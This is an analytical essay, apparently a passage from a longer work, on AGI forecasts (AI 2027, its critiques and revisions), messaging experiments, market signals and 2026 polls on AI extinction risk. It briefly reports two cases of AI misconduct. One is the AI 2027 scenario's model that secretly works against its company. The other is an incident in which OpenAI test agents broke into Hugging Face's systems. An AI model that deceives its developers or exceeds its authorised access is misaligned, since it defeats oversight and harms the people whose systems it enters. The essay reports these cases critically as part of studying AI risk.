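The pessimistic statement, the closest to a warning, made people more likely to want intervention and did not significantly affect their willingness to sign a petition. The claim in the paper's subtitle that politicizing AI "reduces mobilization potential" therefore does not apply well to warnings. The balanced statement did reduce signing, but almost entirely because it put people off the optimistic petition, so a campaigner for tighter rules would have lost little by mentioning AI's benefits as well as its dangers.

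When Battiston and colleagues questioned 2,991 of the participants again about two months later, those who had read different statements no longer differed in the policies they wanted. Donald Trump had been elected and the German government had fallen in the meantime, and either event could have made people forget a short text. About 43% of all participants said they would sign a petition, but only around 3% did so on the petition website. The survey company allowed the link only at the very end, which probably reduced the number of signatures, but the gap is a reason for caution about any study that asks people what they would do. The study is a discussion paper, which other researchers had not yet reviewed for a journal.

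None of the statements changed how likely people thought they were to lose their own jobs. The pessimistic statement still increased demand for political action, perhaps because people were thinking about the country rather than themselves. *Rage Against the Machine?* (Haslberger, Gingrich and Bhatia, 2024) reports a similar pattern among 1,041 working-age adults in Britain. People who tried generative AI during the experiment did not feel more at risk and became more positive about the technology, but they also became more supportive of progressive social policy.

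In Menon and Zhang's study, by contrast, concern rose and policy preferences stayed the same. Evidently a message may raise people's concern without changing which policies they support, or change their policy support without making them fear for themselves.

A demonstration may persuade people more than a statement. Battiston and colleagues describe an experiment by Anelli and colleagues (2025), in which workers watched a video of a language model performing the most frequent core task of their own occupation. The video affected their support for a tax on automation and for AI regulation, but not for ordinary redistribution. The sceptics in the 2023 project also said that demonstrations would persuade them more than theory. But nobody has compared such a video with a near date in the same experiment, so the evidence that the video works better is indirect.

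### Jobs and children against extinction

In *From Catastrophic to Concrete* (2025), Trippenbach, Scala and colleagues tried to find out which dangers would make people act. In October 2025 they tested 18 short messages on 1,063 Americans, three on each of six themes: jobs, children, mental health, inequality, weapons of mass destruction and existential risk. Each participant answered 15 questions. Each question showed four randomly chosen messages, and the participant picked the most and the least compelling as a reason to take an action such as signing a petition or contacting a representative. These repeated choices let researchers rank the messages without relying on ratings, which some people give generously and others harshly.

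Messages about jobs scored highest on average, followed by those about children, and those about existential risk scored lowest. The abstract says existential risk was the lowest-performing theme in every demographic group, but according to the body of the paper, it was worst or second-worst in most groups and fourth of six among people aged 18 to 24.

Trippenbach and colleagues argue that people avoid reminders of death, underestimate exponential growth and struggle to engage with dangers unlike any they have experienced. They acknowledge that they inferred these explanations from research on other subjects and did not test them on AI. Participants may simply have thought extinction unlikely, or doubted that contacting a representative would prevent it.

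The ranking is also only relative. People had to choose the best and worst of four messages, so one could come last even if all four would persuade them. The study had no control group that saw no messages, so it cannot show that the jobs messages would make anyone act, or that the extinction messages would not. The researchers' focus groups give some reason to doubt that the jobs messages would. Participants cared a great deal about employment but seldom connected the danger to politics, and often thought it was up to them to retrain.

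With only three messages per theme, one badly written message can also change a theme's result. The mental health theme scored poorly largely because of one line about an AI therapist that made the speaker doubt what was real. Without that line, the theme's average would have been close to neutral. The researchers work for organisations that campaign or advise on AI and similar issues, and they wanted to know how to build public pressure for regulation. This does not invalidate the scores, but a replication by people with no stake in the campaign would be useful.

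The study is sometimes useful to critics who say that talk of extinction crowds out real problems, because it made participants choose between the two. People who can rate them separately tend to worry about both. *US public attitudes towards artificial intelligence wave 2* asked Americans to rate their agreement with several positions on a scale from −3 to +3. The average was 1.4 for a position focused on ethical problems and 1.2 for the view that AI poses a significant danger, and people who agreed with one tended to agree with the other. Agreement with the ethical position fell to 1.0 when the wording set it against "speculative" harms, so some people who care about present harms were unwilling to dismiss future ones. Hoes and Gilardi's experiments on headlines also found little sign that worry about extinction displaces worry about immediate harm.

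## AI 2027: a dated forecast checked against events

The people in Menon and Zhang's experiment read a date with little explanation of where it came from. *AI 2027* (Kokotajlo, Alexander and colleagues, April 2025) instead supports a near date with a statistical model and a long story. The story describes month by month how AI might come to surpass people at every task during 2027. It gives figures for revenue, test scores and computing power from 2025 onwards, so readers could start checking it long before 2027.

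### The story and its dates

Daniel Kokotajlo, who led the project, had worked on governance at OpenAI. He left in 2024 because he thought the company was acting recklessly, according to The Star's *This AI forecast predicts storms ahead* (2025). Eli Lifland ranked first on the all-time leaderboard of RAND's forecasting initiative. Thomas Larsen had founded an AI policy group, and Romeo Dean was studying computer science at Harvard. Scott Alexander rewrote the text to make it more readable. The team ran about 25 role-playing exercises and took comments from more than 100 people.

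AI 2027 follows a fictional American company called OpenBrain, which uses its AI mainly to speed up its own research. In early 2026, AI makes OpenBrain's work on algorithms 50% faster. China steals the company's best model in February 2027. In March, 200,000 copies of a new model do the work of 50,000 of the best human programmers, each working at 30 times normal speed. But progress on algorithms becomes only four times faster, because faster programming doesn't remove the other limits on research. A later model secretly works against the company, and in October 2027 a whistleblower tells the New York Times. In one ending, OpenBrain races on and humanity dies, and in the other, it slows down and people stay in control.

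The year in *AI 2027* was its authors' modal year for AGI, the single year they considered most likely. Their medians were later, so they thought AGI had less than a 50% chance of arriving by the end of 2027. To use invented numbers, a forecaster might give AGI an 8% chance of arriving in 2026, 18% in 2027, 14% in 2028, 9% in 2029 and 6% in 2030, with the rest later or never. The modal year is 2027, but the chance of AGI having arrived is only 26% by the end of that year and doesn't reach 50% until 2030. When *AI 2027* came out, Kokotajlo's median for AGI was 2028 and Lifland's was 2031. Alexander's announcement on Astral Codex Ten, *Introducing AI 2027*, was subtitled "Or maybe 2028, it's complicated".

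Lifland said in an August 2026 interview, AXRP's *Eli Lifland on AI 2027*, that they chose the story's timeline because it was close to Kokotajlo's median when they began writing. He also said that a vague forecast is more likely to be true, but that working through a specific one is useful even if it is unlikely. Each added detail makes the whole story less probable. If each of ten steps has an 80% chance of happening once the earlier steps have happened, the chance that all ten happen is only about 11%.

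### METR's time horizon and how the forecast extended it

The forecast relied heavily on METR's time horizon. METR times skilled people on a set of software tasks and has AI models attempt the same tasks. Models succeed less often on tasks that take people longer, so METR fits a curve to the results. A model's time horizon is the task length at which the curve shows it succeeding 50% or 80% of the time. Task length means the time a person needs, and the model may need only a few minutes for a task that takes a person an hour.

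METR reported in March 2025 that the time horizon had doubled about every seven months since 2019. Growth seemed faster since 2024, and Kokotajlo and colleagues gave a doubling time of four months for that period. One version of their model forecast when AI would become a "superhuman coder" by extending METR's trend until the time horizon was long enough. A superhuman coder could do any programming task as well as the best engineer at a leading AI company, but much faster and more cheaply.

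titotal (2025), in *A deep critique of AI 2027’s bad timeline models*, reconstructed the calculation from the authors' code. The 80% time horizon starts at 15 minutes, METR's figure for Claude 3.7 Sonnet, and the first doubling takes 4.5 months. In the "superexponential" version, each doubling takes 10% less time than the one before. The time needed for *n* doublings is then

4.5 × (1 − 0.9^n) / 0.1 months

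The table compares this with a constant doubling time of 4.5 months.

| Doublings | 80% time horizon | Months at a constant rate | Months if each doubling is 10% shorter |
|---|---|---|---|
| 2 | 1 hour | 9 | 8.6 |
| 5 | 8 hours | 22.5 | 18.4 |
| 10 | 256 hours | 45 | 29.3 |
| 16.3 | About 10 years of work | 73 | 37 |
| No limit | Infinite | Never | 45 |

Nikola Jurkovic, one of the forecasters, thought a time horizon of about 256 hours, or a month and a half of work, would be enough for a superhuman coder. If the curves start at the release of Claude 3.7 Sonnet in February 2025, the accelerating one reaches that horizon in the summer of 2027 and the one with a constant doubling time reaches it in late 2028. With METR's long-run doubling time of seven months, it would take until the end of 2030. Lifland thought a superhuman coder would need a time horizon of ten years. The full model adds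 delays and assumes that AI speeds up AI research, so its dates differ somewhat from these.

The curves are hard to tell apart in the early years. METR's figure of 3 hours and 6 minutes for Claude Mythos Preview is about 3.6 doublings above 15 minutes. That increase should take 14 months on the accelerating curve and 16 at the constant rate. Anthropic announced the model about 13 months after releasing Claude 3.7 Sonnet. The result slightly favours the faster curve, but METR changed its set of tasks in between, and one model can easily be a month or two ahead of a trend.

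A long time horizon also does not mean that a model can do a programmer's job or make a skilled programmer faster. METR's tasks come with clear instructions and a way to score the result, while real projects often have neither. The people METR timed were not top experts and did not know the code beforehand. An experienced employee would finish many of the tasks sooner, so the horizon measured against that employee would be shorter. In METR's randomised trial of AI tools from early 2025, experienced open-source programmers took longer when they were allowed to use AI.

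### titotal's criticism and the authors' reply

titotal, a computational physicist who writes under that name, objected most strongly to the accelerating curve. It reaches an infinite time horizon after 45 months whatever the starting point, because infinitely many shrinking doublings fit into a finite time. A Reddit user tested this by starting the simulation at 15 nanoseconds instead of 15 minutes, and it still often predicted a superhuman coder within a few years. On the accelerating curve alone, that change delays a time horizon of 256 hours by only about 15 months, although the starting point is 60 billion times shorter.

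AI 2027 gave this curve about a 40% probability and set the 10% reduction without any range of uncertainty. titotal fitted a different accelerating curve to METR's data that matched about equally well. Fitted to the same data, AI 2027's type of curve predicted an infinite time horizon by 2030, while titotal's predicted a horizon of a few months. titotal also drew six curves, each defensible with a plausible story about the data, that put superhuman coders anywhere from less than a year away to never.

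The forecasters preferred a second version of their model, which began by estimating when AI would match the best people on RE-Bench, a set of research engineering tasks. They described fitting a curve to past scores, but titotal found that the simulation instead used dates they had chosen themselves, partly based on the curve. titotal also ran the model's assumptions backwards and found they implied that AI research was 66% faster in 2025 than in 2022, whereas Jurkovic's own estimate of the speed-up from AI was 3% to 30%.

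Lifland and Kokotajlo paid titotal a $500 bounty for finding mistakes. They withdrew one argument for acceleration and agreed that a graph they had shared widely did not represent their model well. But they still thought superhuman coders by 2027 were a serious possibility, and argued that an AGI forecast has to include factors nobody has measured and that theirs was still the least bad model available. *Analyzing a critique of the AI 2027 timeline forecasts*, an outside review, welcomed the substance of titotal's work but argued that it sometimes demanded too close a match with past data. Changes to the AI 2027 model announced in July 2025 moved its median 1.5 years later.

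titotal's criticism gives readers good reason to treat the model as a detailed statement of what its authors believe, rather than as separate evidence for it. It does not show that AGI is far away, and titotal offered no alternative date. A model that depends on a few guesses can also err in the other direction. In a passage that a reader quotes under *Grading AI 2027’s 2025 Predictions*, Alexander looks back at an earlier and well-known model by the researcher Ajeya Cotra. It assumed that algorithms would improve by about 30% a year, but the true figure was about 200%, so AI progressed faster than the model implied.

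### "AI as Normal Technology"

Twelve days after *AI 2027* appeared, two Princeton computer scientists, Arvind Narayanan and Sayash Kapoor, published a rival view in *AI as Normal Technology* (2025). They expect AI to transform the economy, but over decades, as electricity did. They distinguish between advances in AI methods, the development of useful products, and people's adoption of those products. A breakthrough can happen quickly, but organisations take much longer to change how they work. Factory owners who replaced a steam engine with an electric motor gained little at first. The large gains came decades later, after they had redesigned their buildings and retrained their workers.

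Safety concerns also slow adoption. Narayanan and Kapoor describe a tool that the health software company Epic sold to hospitals to predict sepsis, a dangerous reaction to infection. It did well in the company's own tests but missed two-thirds of cases when outside researchers checked it. It relied partly on whether a doctor had already prescribed antibiotics. Hospitals with this kind of experience will want long trials before they rely on another tool, however well it scores on a benchmark.

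This argument works well against the idea that AI will soon do most jobs. It is weaker against the central step in *AI 2027*, because OpenBrain uses its AI for its own research and doesn't have to persuade a hospital or a regulator. Narayanan and Kapoor can answer that research also depends on slow experiments and on knowledge that people gain only by using a technology. The two camps therefore disagree about whether an AI company can avoid those limits, and this is one of their main disagreements.

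In November 2025, members of both camps published a joint article in the magazine Asterisk, *Common Ground between AI 2027 & AI as Normal Technology*. They agreed that AI would remain a normal technology until someone built "strong AGI", and that strong AGI would not be normal if it arrived soon. They expected AI to pass most existing benchmarks soon but thought it might still fail at mundane tasks. They also agreed that nobody has solved alignment, that AI should not control critical systems, and that governments need to be able to notice if a company's AI starts rapidly improving itself in secret. They still disagreed about how likely strong AGI was in the next few years, but they supported many of the same policies.

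### Later dates, then earlier ones

OpenAI released GPT-5 on 7 August 2025, after more than two years of public anticipation. Many users found it only modestly better than the models they already had, and Gary Marcus called it "overdue, overhyped and underwhelming". METR estimated GPT-5's 50% time horizon at 2 hours and 17 minutes, compared with about an hour and a half for o3, released in April. That increase implies a doubling time of roughly six months, which is some evidence against the four-month doubling in *AI 2027* but in line with METR's longer trend. Much of the disappointment came from what people had expected of GPT-5.

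Kokotajlo moved his median to the end of 2029 that month, but he attributed the change to a conversation with another researcher, Ryan Greenblatt, rather than to the launch. *Clarifying how our AI timelines forecasts have changed since AI 2027* (Lifland, Kokotajlo and Halstead, 2026) gives a history of Kokotajlo's and Lifland's estimates.

| When they gave the forecast | Kokotajlo's median for AGI | Lifland's median for AGI |
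|---|---|---|
| 2021 | 2029 | 2060 |
| January 2024 | 2027 | 2038 |
| April 2025 | 2028 | 2031 |
| July–August 2025 | End of 2029 | 2033 |
| November 2025 | 2030 | 2035 |
| January 2026 | December 2030 | January 2035 |

Kokotajlo's and Lifland's forecasts were 31 years apart in 2021 and about four years apart by January 2026, mostly because Lifland came to expect AGI much sooner. Both forecasts moved later over the last year in the table. In April 2025, Kokotajlo thought AGI was about three years away, but by January 2026 he thought it was nearly five years away.

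Several newspapers reported the change misleadingly. The Guardian's headline was "Leading AI expert delays timeline for its possible destruction of humanity". Lifland and colleagues complained that such articles compared the old modal year, 2027, with newer medians, which made the delay look longer than it was. Some articles also attributed to Kokotajlo a date calculated on the group's website from Lifland's assumptions. The authors accepted part of the blame for not displaying their old medians prominently. They had also put a year in the title, and few people who hear "AI 2027" will guess that the authors' medians were later than 2027.

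In April 2026 the group moved its dates earlier again. AI Futures Project's *Q1 2026 Timelines Update* (2026) reports that Kokotajlo's median for an "automated coder" went from late 2029 to mid-2028, and that Lifland's moved by a similar amount. An automated coder is AI so useful that a leading company would rather lay off all its human programmers than stop using it. Another forecaster, commenting under the update, said his own dates fell between Kokotajlo's and Lifland's, then looked again, corrected himself and admitted that his views "aren't that stable on reflection". A change of a year or so may therefore result as much from the difficulty of putting a number on a belief as from developments in AI.

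Later in 2026 the group moved its dates slightly earlier again. It also decided that its forecasts would assume AI advances as fast as is technically feasible, with no government intervention to slow it. This makes the forecasts clearer but harder to prove wrong, because a missed date will no longer count as a failure if a government or a company slows development.

### Grading the first year

In *Grading AI 2027's 2025 Predictions*, Lifland and Kokotajlo (2026) compared the scenario's numerical predictions for 2025 with what happened. They calculated the pace of progress on each one relative to the prediction, and put overall progress at about 65% of the predicted pace. They judged most of the qualitative predictions to be on track.

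The single figure covers predictions that varied widely in accuracy. AI 2027 predicted that the best score on SWE-bench Verified, a test of fixing real software problems, would rise from 72% to 85% by mid-2025, but it reached only 74.5%. OpenAI's annualised revenue reached about $20 billion, slightly more than the $18 billion in the story, while its valuation reached $500 billion four months later than predicted. The coding time horizon was advancing 1.04 times as fast as in a typical run of the model that matched the story, but only 0.66 times as fast as in the faulty graph originally published.

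The lowest grade was for "uplift", the amount by which AI speeds up the software side of AI research. In a discussion on the blog Second Thoughts, one of the graders said this was mostly because they had overestimated uplift in early 2025, before METR published its trial of AI tools. Their estimate for the end of 2025 was about the same as their original estimate for the start of the year.

Lifland and Kokotajlo graded their own forecast. Seven of the 15 predictions were about computing power, so they averaged within categories before combining the results. This gave a lower score than averaging all 15 directly (75%) or taking the median (84%). They also published a spreadsheet so others could check the arithmetic. But Sarma and colleagues recommend that independent people check influential AI forecasts, and nobody independent chose which of the story's claims to grade. One reader thought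 Lifland and Kokotajlo had graded themselves generously on the claim that companies update their models "frequently", since the story never said how often that was.

When the group repeated the exercise later in 2026, it estimated that events were moving at 70% to 90% of the story's pace, and Kokotajlo used about 75%. The increase is hard to interpret because the group had removed some older predictions, including the mid-2025 test scores, on which progress had been slow. The group also recorded misses. For example, it saw no sign that China's leaders had committed fully to the AI race and begun merging the country's AI companies into one project, as they do in the story in mid-2026.

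Lifland and Kokotajlo used the grade to adjust their dates. In the story, AI goes from automating programming to vastly surpassing people during 2027, roughly 21 to 33 months after publication. Dividing by 0.65 gives 32 to 51 months, or late 2027 to mid-2029. After allowing for slower growth in computing power and in the number of researchers, they moved the period to between mid-2028 and mid-2030.

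This calculation assumes that the rest of the story will be late by the same proportion as its first year. But the predictions for 2025 and 2026 mostly extended existing trends, and Kokotajlo and colleagues called them much better grounded than what followed. The more disputed claim is that AI will then start to speed up its own development enormously. A person could predict the same revenue and test scores for 2025 and reject that claim. Epoch AI's *How well did forecasters predict 2025 AI progress?* similarly argues that people can expect the same benchmark scores and still disagree about the date of AGI, because they disagree about how much the scores mean.

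The figures for the end of 2026 are harder to meet. In a typical run of the model that matches the story, AI has an 80% time horizon of about three working weeks by the end of the year. METR's figure in May was about three hours, so it would have to double more than five times in under eight months. Lifland and Kokotajlo still expected that, at the end of the year, they would be unable to say with much confidence whether the story's rapid acceleration would begin in 2027.

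### How people judge a forecaster who revises

Good forecasters revise their dates as evidence arrives, but a long series of changes in the same direction suggests that a forecaster is slow to learn from events. Someone who can foresee moving their date later next year should move it now. Kokotajlo moved his date later four times in a row from February 2025 to January 2026, which on its own might suggest this problem. But he had moved it much earlier between 2018 and 2022, from about 2070 to 2027, and the group moved its dates earlier again in 2026. That record doesn't look like someone who keeps postponing a date to protect a belief.

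Audiences may view experts less favourably when they revise their claims. In *A brief forewarning intervention overcomes negative effects of salient changes in COVID-19 guidance* (2021), Gretton and colleagues reported two experiments on official pandemic advice. People thought less of scientists and health authorities when a description emphasised that their advice had changed. In the second experiment, with 1,399 participants, the effect disappeared when people first read a short warning that advice may change as scientists learn more.

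The direction of a revision also affects how close an event feels. Maglio and Polman found in *Revising Probability Estimates* (2016) that people felt closer to an event whose probability had risen from 20% to 30% than to one whose probability had fallen from 40% to 30%, apparently because they expected the trend to continue. A forecaster who moves a predicted date from 2028 to 2030 may therefore leave an audience less concerned than one who moves it from 2032 to 2030.

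Neither study was about AGI, but if the results carry over, forecasters should say from the start that they expect to revise their forecasts. The group's April 2026 update was subtitled "We told you we'd be updating in both directions!", yet most of the newspapers that covered the January changes had not passed on that warning.

Even forecasters who revise openly have to give probabilities so that others can judge the result. Anthropic has predicted extremely capable AI by early 2027. Redwood Research's *What's up with Anthropic predicting AGI by early 2027?* predicts that this will be clearly wrong by the middle of that year, but notes that Anthropic's probability is unclear because only some of its statements imply more than 50%. If such AI doesn't arrive in time, readers won't know whether Anthropic was badly wrong or had only described a possibility.

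### Public bets

A bet can test whether people believe what they say, because a false claim may cost them money. At the end of 2024, Gary Marcus and Miles Brundage, a former policy researcher at OpenAI, bet on whether AI would be able to do at least eight of ten tasks by the end of 2027. The tasks include following the plot of a new film, writing 10,000 lines of bug-free code, writing a book good enough for a Pulitzer Prize and making a discovery worthy of a Nobel Prize. Marcus will give $2,000 to a charity of Brundage's choice if AI succeeds, and Brundage will give $20,000 to one of Marcus's choice if it doesn't.

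On those terms, Brundage would expect to come out ahead only if he put his chance of winning above 91% (20,000 divided by 22,000). He may have accepted worse odds because the money goes to charity and the bet attracts attention to the subject, so the amounts are weak evidence of his exact probability. The list of tasks is more useful, since both men accepted it in advance, although judges will still have to decide what counts as a book of Pulitzer quality. Marcus also made an interim forecast that no single system would do more than four of the tasks by the end of 2025, which is recorded in *2025 in AI predictions*.

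A willingness to bet is much better evidence of sincerity than of accuracy. The same collection includes a prediction by the programmer Victor Taelin, who offered to bet "up to 100k" that his company would have AGI by the end of 2025. He defined AGI as an algorithm that could prove theorems in a proof assistant as competently as he could. The collection marks the prediction as false.

Ordinary bets also work poorly for people who expect a catastrophe, because they couldn't collect their winnings if it happened. The sceptic can solve this by paying first, as the economist Bryan Caplan did in 2017 when he gave the AI researcher Eliezer Yudkowsky $100. Yudkowsky has to pay back $200, adjusted for inflation, if people are still living on the Earth's surface at the start of 2030. A reader discussing *AI 2027* on the Effective Altruism Forum offered to bet up to $10,000 against short timelines,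 but acknowledged that believers might get better terms from a bank loan. If many people expected short timelines and borrowed for that reason, interest rates would rise.

### Long-term interest rates

Trevor Chow, Basil Halperin and J. Zachary Mazlish made this argument in *AGI and the EMH* (2023). The initials stand for the efficient-market hypothesis, the idea that market prices already reflect what investors know. People save less if they expect to be much richer soon, because an extra dollar will then be worth less to them. They also save less if they expect to die. Either way, borrowers have to offer higher interest to attract money. A standard approximation is

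r = ρ + θg + m

Here *r* is the interest rate after inflation, ρ measures impatience, *g* is expected growth in consumption, θ is how quickly extra consumption loses value to a person, and *m* is the yearly chance of extinction. Suppose, for illustration, that ρ is 1% and θ is 1. If people expect 2% growth and no extinction, the interest rate is 3%. If they expect AGI to raise growth to 10%, the rate is 11%. If they expect ordinary growth and a 5% yearly chance of extinction, the rate is 8%. Expecting either a good or a bad outcome from AGI should therefore raise rates. Chow, Halperin and Mazlish found that rates on long-term bonds were low, and concluded that markets did not expect such AI within about 30 years.

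*Do Markets Believe in Transformative AI?* (2025), by Isaiah Andrews and Maryam Farboodi, examined changes in US bond yields, rather than their level, around major AI model releases in 2023 and 2024. Long-term yields typically fell and stayed lower for weeks. In the paper's economic model, this means investors came to expect slower consumption growth or gave less probability to extreme outcomes, such as extinction or an end to scarcity. But a fall after a release only shows how the news compared with what investors had expected. Investors who had expected a better AI model could lower their estimates and still expect a great deal from AI.

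Interest rates may not reveal beliefs about AGI so directly, for several reasons. Workers who fear that AI will take their jobs may save more, which pushes rates down. If most of the gains go to the owners of AI companies, most people won't expect to be richer and so will have no reason to save less. Investors who expect AGI may have too little money to move the government bond market, and many would rather buy shares in chip makers than bet on interest rates for 20 years. Sarma and colleagues treat investment in AI as an informative signal because investors risk their own money, but much of that investment could also pay off if AI is a normal technology.

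Markets may also be wrong, and a modest belief in AGI would be hard to see in the data. In the invented example, investors who gave a 10% chance to growth of 10% and a 90% chance to growth of 2% would expect average growth of 2.8%, so the interest rate would be 3.8% instead of 3%. Government borrowing or a change in central-bank policy could easily move rates by that much. Low rates are therefore fairly good evidence that investors as a group are not confident of AGI soon, but we can't tell from them whether investors give it a 10% chance or none.

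## September 2026: a resignation, a call to slow down, and the polls

Market prices may reflect what investors think of AGI, but most other people's views are known only through polls. In September 2026 pollsters repeatedly asked Americans whether AI might destroy humanity, shortly after a researcher resigned from Anthropic with a public warning and after the company's chief executive called for a slowdown. The argument that followed was more about extinction than AGI, but it raised the same doubts about dates and motives.

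### From Hugging Face to the White House

Between 11 and 13 July, AI agents (programs that pursue a goal over many steps) that OpenAI was testing broke into the systems of Hugging Face, which hosts AI models. Neither company knew at first, according to *Three in four Americans say AI firms not doing enough*, a Reuters report in The Straits Times. METR investigated and reported in August that about 700 of some 1,200 agents had taken part.

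On 8 September Jacob Coxon, a 27-year-old British researcher, announced on X that he was leaving Anthropic after four months. He had previously worked at OpenAI. He accused both companies of "racing straight to self-improving superintelligence and gambling with our lives". He also wrote that those who build AI sincerely think it "could kill us all by the end of the decade". By the next day the post had more than 115 million views, according to *Scoop* (Mills, 2026), an Axios report based on an interview with Coxon.

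Evan Hubinger, who leads alignment science at Anthropic, replied that Coxon was right and that the company had no plan yet (Stanciuc, 2026, *An Anthropic researcher quit saying AI labs are gambling with our lives*). He put the chance of AI wiping out humanity within the next decade at more than 10%. On 9 September, Geoffrey Hinton told the BBC's Newsnight that this estimate was "not unreasonable".

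Coxon described what other people believe could happen by 2030 and gave no probability. Hubinger gave a probability, but for a period ending in 2036. Neither said when AGI would arrive. Combining their statements into "a 10% chance of extinction by 2030" would misreport both.

Dario Amodei published *We Must Pace the Frontier* on 12 September. He proposed that outside evaluators work inside AI companies, that the companies coordinate how fast they advance, and that governments cooperate internationally. He committed Anthropic to bringing in outside evaluators whatever its rivals did. *כך הצליח ציוץ של חוקר בן 27 לדחות הנפקה של טריליון ד'* (2026), an article in the Israeli newspaper Globes, reports Amodei's warning that autonomous systems might within months gain abilities that would make them hard to control.

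Sam Altman of OpenAI and Elon Musk agreed that companies should pace AI development. Altman also told Fortune that OpenAI would be ill-advised to go public in 2026, mainly because of growing worries about safety. Globes leaves open whether Coxon's post caused this delay or only led Altman to announce one he had already planned. Anthropic kept preparing to go public.

Senator Bernie Sanders proposed a ban on developing superintelligence, but President Trump rejected it because he wanted America to lead the AI race. Trump also called warnings about AI a "hoax", according to The Pulse of NH's *Most Americans say AI is bad for society, oppose more data centers*. On 29 September he met the heads of several AI companies and said they had signed a "constitution" to police themselves. The agreement is voluntary. European Commission President Ursula von der Leyen supported a more cautious approach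 to the most powerful models.

### "Not a marketing stunt"

Coxon expected people to call his warning advertising, and wrote that it was "not a marketing stunt". Serazio (2026), a professor of communication at Boston College, replied in *AI might “kill us all.” That’s still a savvy sales pitch* that a warning can be both alarmist and advertising. He argues that companies hoping for trillion-dollar share sales need investors to believe the technology is immensely powerful, and that if AI can wipe out civilisation, it can also handle routine office work such as email.

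Serazio says Coxon and Amodei are part of the sales pitch whether or not they intend it, so proving their sincerity would not refute his claim. But he needs evidence that fear helps sell AI. He notes that investors have put hundreds of billions of dollars into AI since March 2023, when Musk and others signed an open letter calling for a pause, but they might have done so without the letter. His study of more than seventy AI commercials found themes such as empowerment and efficiency, so advertisers evidently don't rely on fear to sell AI to the public, though investors may respond to different messages.

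The Canadian technology critic Paris Marx questioned whether people in the industry can be trusted to say where the technology is going. The British magazine Prospect complained that journalists had hardly examined where Coxon's and Hubinger's claims came from, and had assumed that people who make the technology must know best. The linguist Emily Bender told the magazine that interviewers believe industry insiders too readily and ignore critics or put them in a "sceptics box".

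The selection effect in earlier surveys of AI researchers partly supports this complaint, since a reporter who interviews only the people building AI will probably hear early dates. Building a model also doesn't teach anyone how governments or armies would respond to a dangerous one. But insiders see new models first and learn about incidents that outsiders may never hear of. Prospect suggests that the industry has come to believe its own myth, and doesn't accuse insiders of lying.

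Writing for the campaign group Pull the Plug, Jones (2026) called the warnings "criti-hype" in *Tech Bros Cry Wolf*. He used the word for companies that criticise themselves to show off their power, whereas Lee Vinsel had mainly used it for outside critics who believe a seller's boasts. Jones objected that Coxon had given little detail about how AI would kill everyone and no evidence that it would. The objection is fair. The Hugging Face incident is evidence that agents can do harm nobody ordered, but breaking into a company's computers is very far from exterminating humanity.

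Jones also argues that repeated alarms leave the public unable to tell warnings of a real catastrophe from publicity for a share sale. But many of the failed predictions he lists are boasts about other technologies, such as Bill Gates's promise in 2004 to eradicate spam and Musk's to put a man on Mars. They are good reasons to distrust the dates technology executives give, but they aren't false alarms about AI. Jones thinks that rogue AI might build bioweapons or attack critical infrastructure, so he accepts more of the danger than his title suggests.

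On 10 September Gary Marcus separately objected to the 2030 date. Even if Coxon, Hubinger and Amodei are sincere, they may be wrong about how soon AI could become so dangerous. The date will also be hard to judge afterwards. If nobody has died by 2031, Coxon can say that he reported only what people thought "could" happen. An estimate like Hubinger's would be hard to judge too, because unless it is far above 10%, survival until 2036 is the most likely outcome. Many listeners will still remember both warnings as false alarms.

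Alex Kantrowitz argued in his newsletter Big Technology that if the warnings were marketing, they were "a massive failure". He pointed out that AI is already unpopular in the United States, and that politicians had seized on the warnings to call for hearings and pauses. AI companies have to grow quickly to justify their valuations, so a pause would hurt them badly.

Altman's decision to postpone OpenAI's share sale fits this argument, if he gave the real reason for it. Hubinger's admission fits better, because saying that a company has no plan doesn't advertise its product. Kantrowitz's case is weaker when a company asks the whole industry to slow down, because a company near the front may lose little if its rivals have to slow down too. His account of a few weeks of political reaction also doesn't refute Serazio, who is writing about the effect of the warnings over several years.

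Kantrowitz doesn't think the warnings are accurate, either. He calls the risk "completely unquantifiable" and says a percentage only makes a guess look mathematical. Hubinger's figure is a guess, but without a number, listeners can't tell whether someone who speaks of "a real danger" means 1% or 50%.

### What the pollsters asked

The research firm Public First polled people for Politico from 13 to 15 September, just after Amodei's essay. The Blaze's *Poll* (2026) gives the American answers. CBS News and YouGov began their poll on 16 September. CBS News' *Will AI harm humans?* says that most Americans worried AI models would act on their own to harm people, and wanted to slow AI development but not stop it. Reuters and Ipsos finished a four-day poll on 20 September.

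The last of the four polls was Quinnipiac University Poll's *The Age Of Artificial Intelligence* (2026). Al-Ahed News' *Poll Finds Most Americans Concerned About AI’s Potential Threat to Humanity* gives its dates and sample. The table compares these polls with the October 2025 Yahoo News/YouGov poll.

| Poll | Dates and number of American adults | Subject of the question | Answers |
|---|---|---|---|
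| Yahoo/YouGov | October 2025 | How likely AI is to destroy humanity | 53% at least somewhat likely |
| Politico/Public First | 13–15 September 2026; 2,064 | How great the risk is that AI will destroy humanity | 17% almost certain, 20% significant, 26% moderate |
| CBS/YouGov | 16–18 September 2026; 2,051 | Whether AI models will act on their own to harm people | Most worried |
| Reuters/Ipsos | 17–20 September 2026; 1,277 | Whether AI companies have done enough to prevent serious harm | 73% worried they have not |
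| Quinnipiac | 24–27 September 2026; 1,202 | Concern that future AI could threaten human survival | 38% very concerned, 35% somewhat |

In the Politico poll, 63% saw at least a moderate risk that AI would destroy humanity. The description at the top of The Express Tribune's *Majority of Americans see risk AI could destroy humanity* (2026) says that about two-thirds of respondents warned of "moderate risk", but only 26% chose that answer, and the rest of the two-thirds chose a higher risk.

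Public First asked the same questions in Britain, Germany, Spain, Canada and France. Irtafax's *Розвиток ШІ хочуть пригальмувати* (2026), a Ukrainian report, says that between 55% and 65% of people in each country saw at least a moderate risk, and between 45% and 51% wanted a pause in developing more powerful AI. On average, 12% gave the most extreme answer, that AI would almost certainly destroy humanity. Americans were more likely to give that answer than people in these countries.

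The difference between Yahoo's 53% in October 2025 and Politico's 63% in September 2026 doesn't show that the warnings frightened more people, because the two polls asked different questions. Someone who thinks there is a 5% chance that AI will destroy humanity could reasonably call that a moderate risk, but would probably not call the event "somewhat likely". That person would be counted in the Politico figure but not the Yahoo one, without having changed their mind. If we count only the 37% in the Politico poll who called the risk significant or the outcome almost certain, fear seems to have fallen.

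Other polls from 2026 show how much the results depend on the question. Jain (2026), in *25% of voters think AI could end humanity and don't care*, reported that 27% of 3,008 registered voters polled from 29 May to 3 June thought human extinction from AI was likely. In October, 33% of Americans told ABC News, the Washington Post and Ipsos that there was a high risk of it. Because the questions differed, the figures of 27% in early June, 73% in late September and 33% in October are not good evidence that fear rose sharply and then fell within weeks.

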